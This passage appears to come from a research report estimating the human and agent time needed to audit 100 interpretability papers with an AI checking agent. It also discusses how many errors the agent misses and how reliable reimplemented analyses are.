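The experts who tested MechEvalAgent took 2.2 hours per project on average. Human-written projects took longer, at 3.35 hours, because they had more code and more complicated documentation. The agent needed about an hour for each human-written project. The estimate below is for 100 human-written papers with code. It assumes that the agent's hour covers one of three runs, that the agent reports four problems per paper (118 divided by 30 is 3.9), and that a person needs ten minutes to confirm or reject each problem.

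| Work | Time per paper | Time for 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do everything | 3.35 hours | 335 hours |
| Agent runs each check three times | 3 hours | 300 hours |
| People review the agent's reports | 40 minutes | 67 hours |

With 20 copies of the agent running at once, its share would take 15 hours. Using the agent would cut the human work from more than eight weeks to less than two. But it missed 23% of the problems the experts found, and reviewing its reports would not reveal them. Ten minutes may also be too short for a subtle problem, and analyses of very large models would take longer to run.

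If the 100 papers were a random sample, perhaps half would have no usable code. An agent could try to rebuild those analyses from the text, but a single attempt would be weak evidence whether it succeeded or failed. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write many programs for each idea, on 31 tasks of classifying rows of data. When they selected a promising idea and kept its best program, that program beat the baseline by 0.80 percentage points on new data. Fresh programs for the same idea beat it by only 0.35 points. More than half of the gain therefore came from the particular program rather than the idea, although a few tasks produced most of the difference. These were not interpretability tasks, but circuit analyses leave at least as many choices open. Several independent rebuilds would be more convincing than one, but would cost several times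 as much.

All of these figures cover only a checklist and a rerun, not new experiments such as the one that showed how poorly the indirect-object circuit reproduces GPT-2 small's mistakes. If each such experiment takes three months, a single researcher would need 25 years to do one for each of 100 papers.
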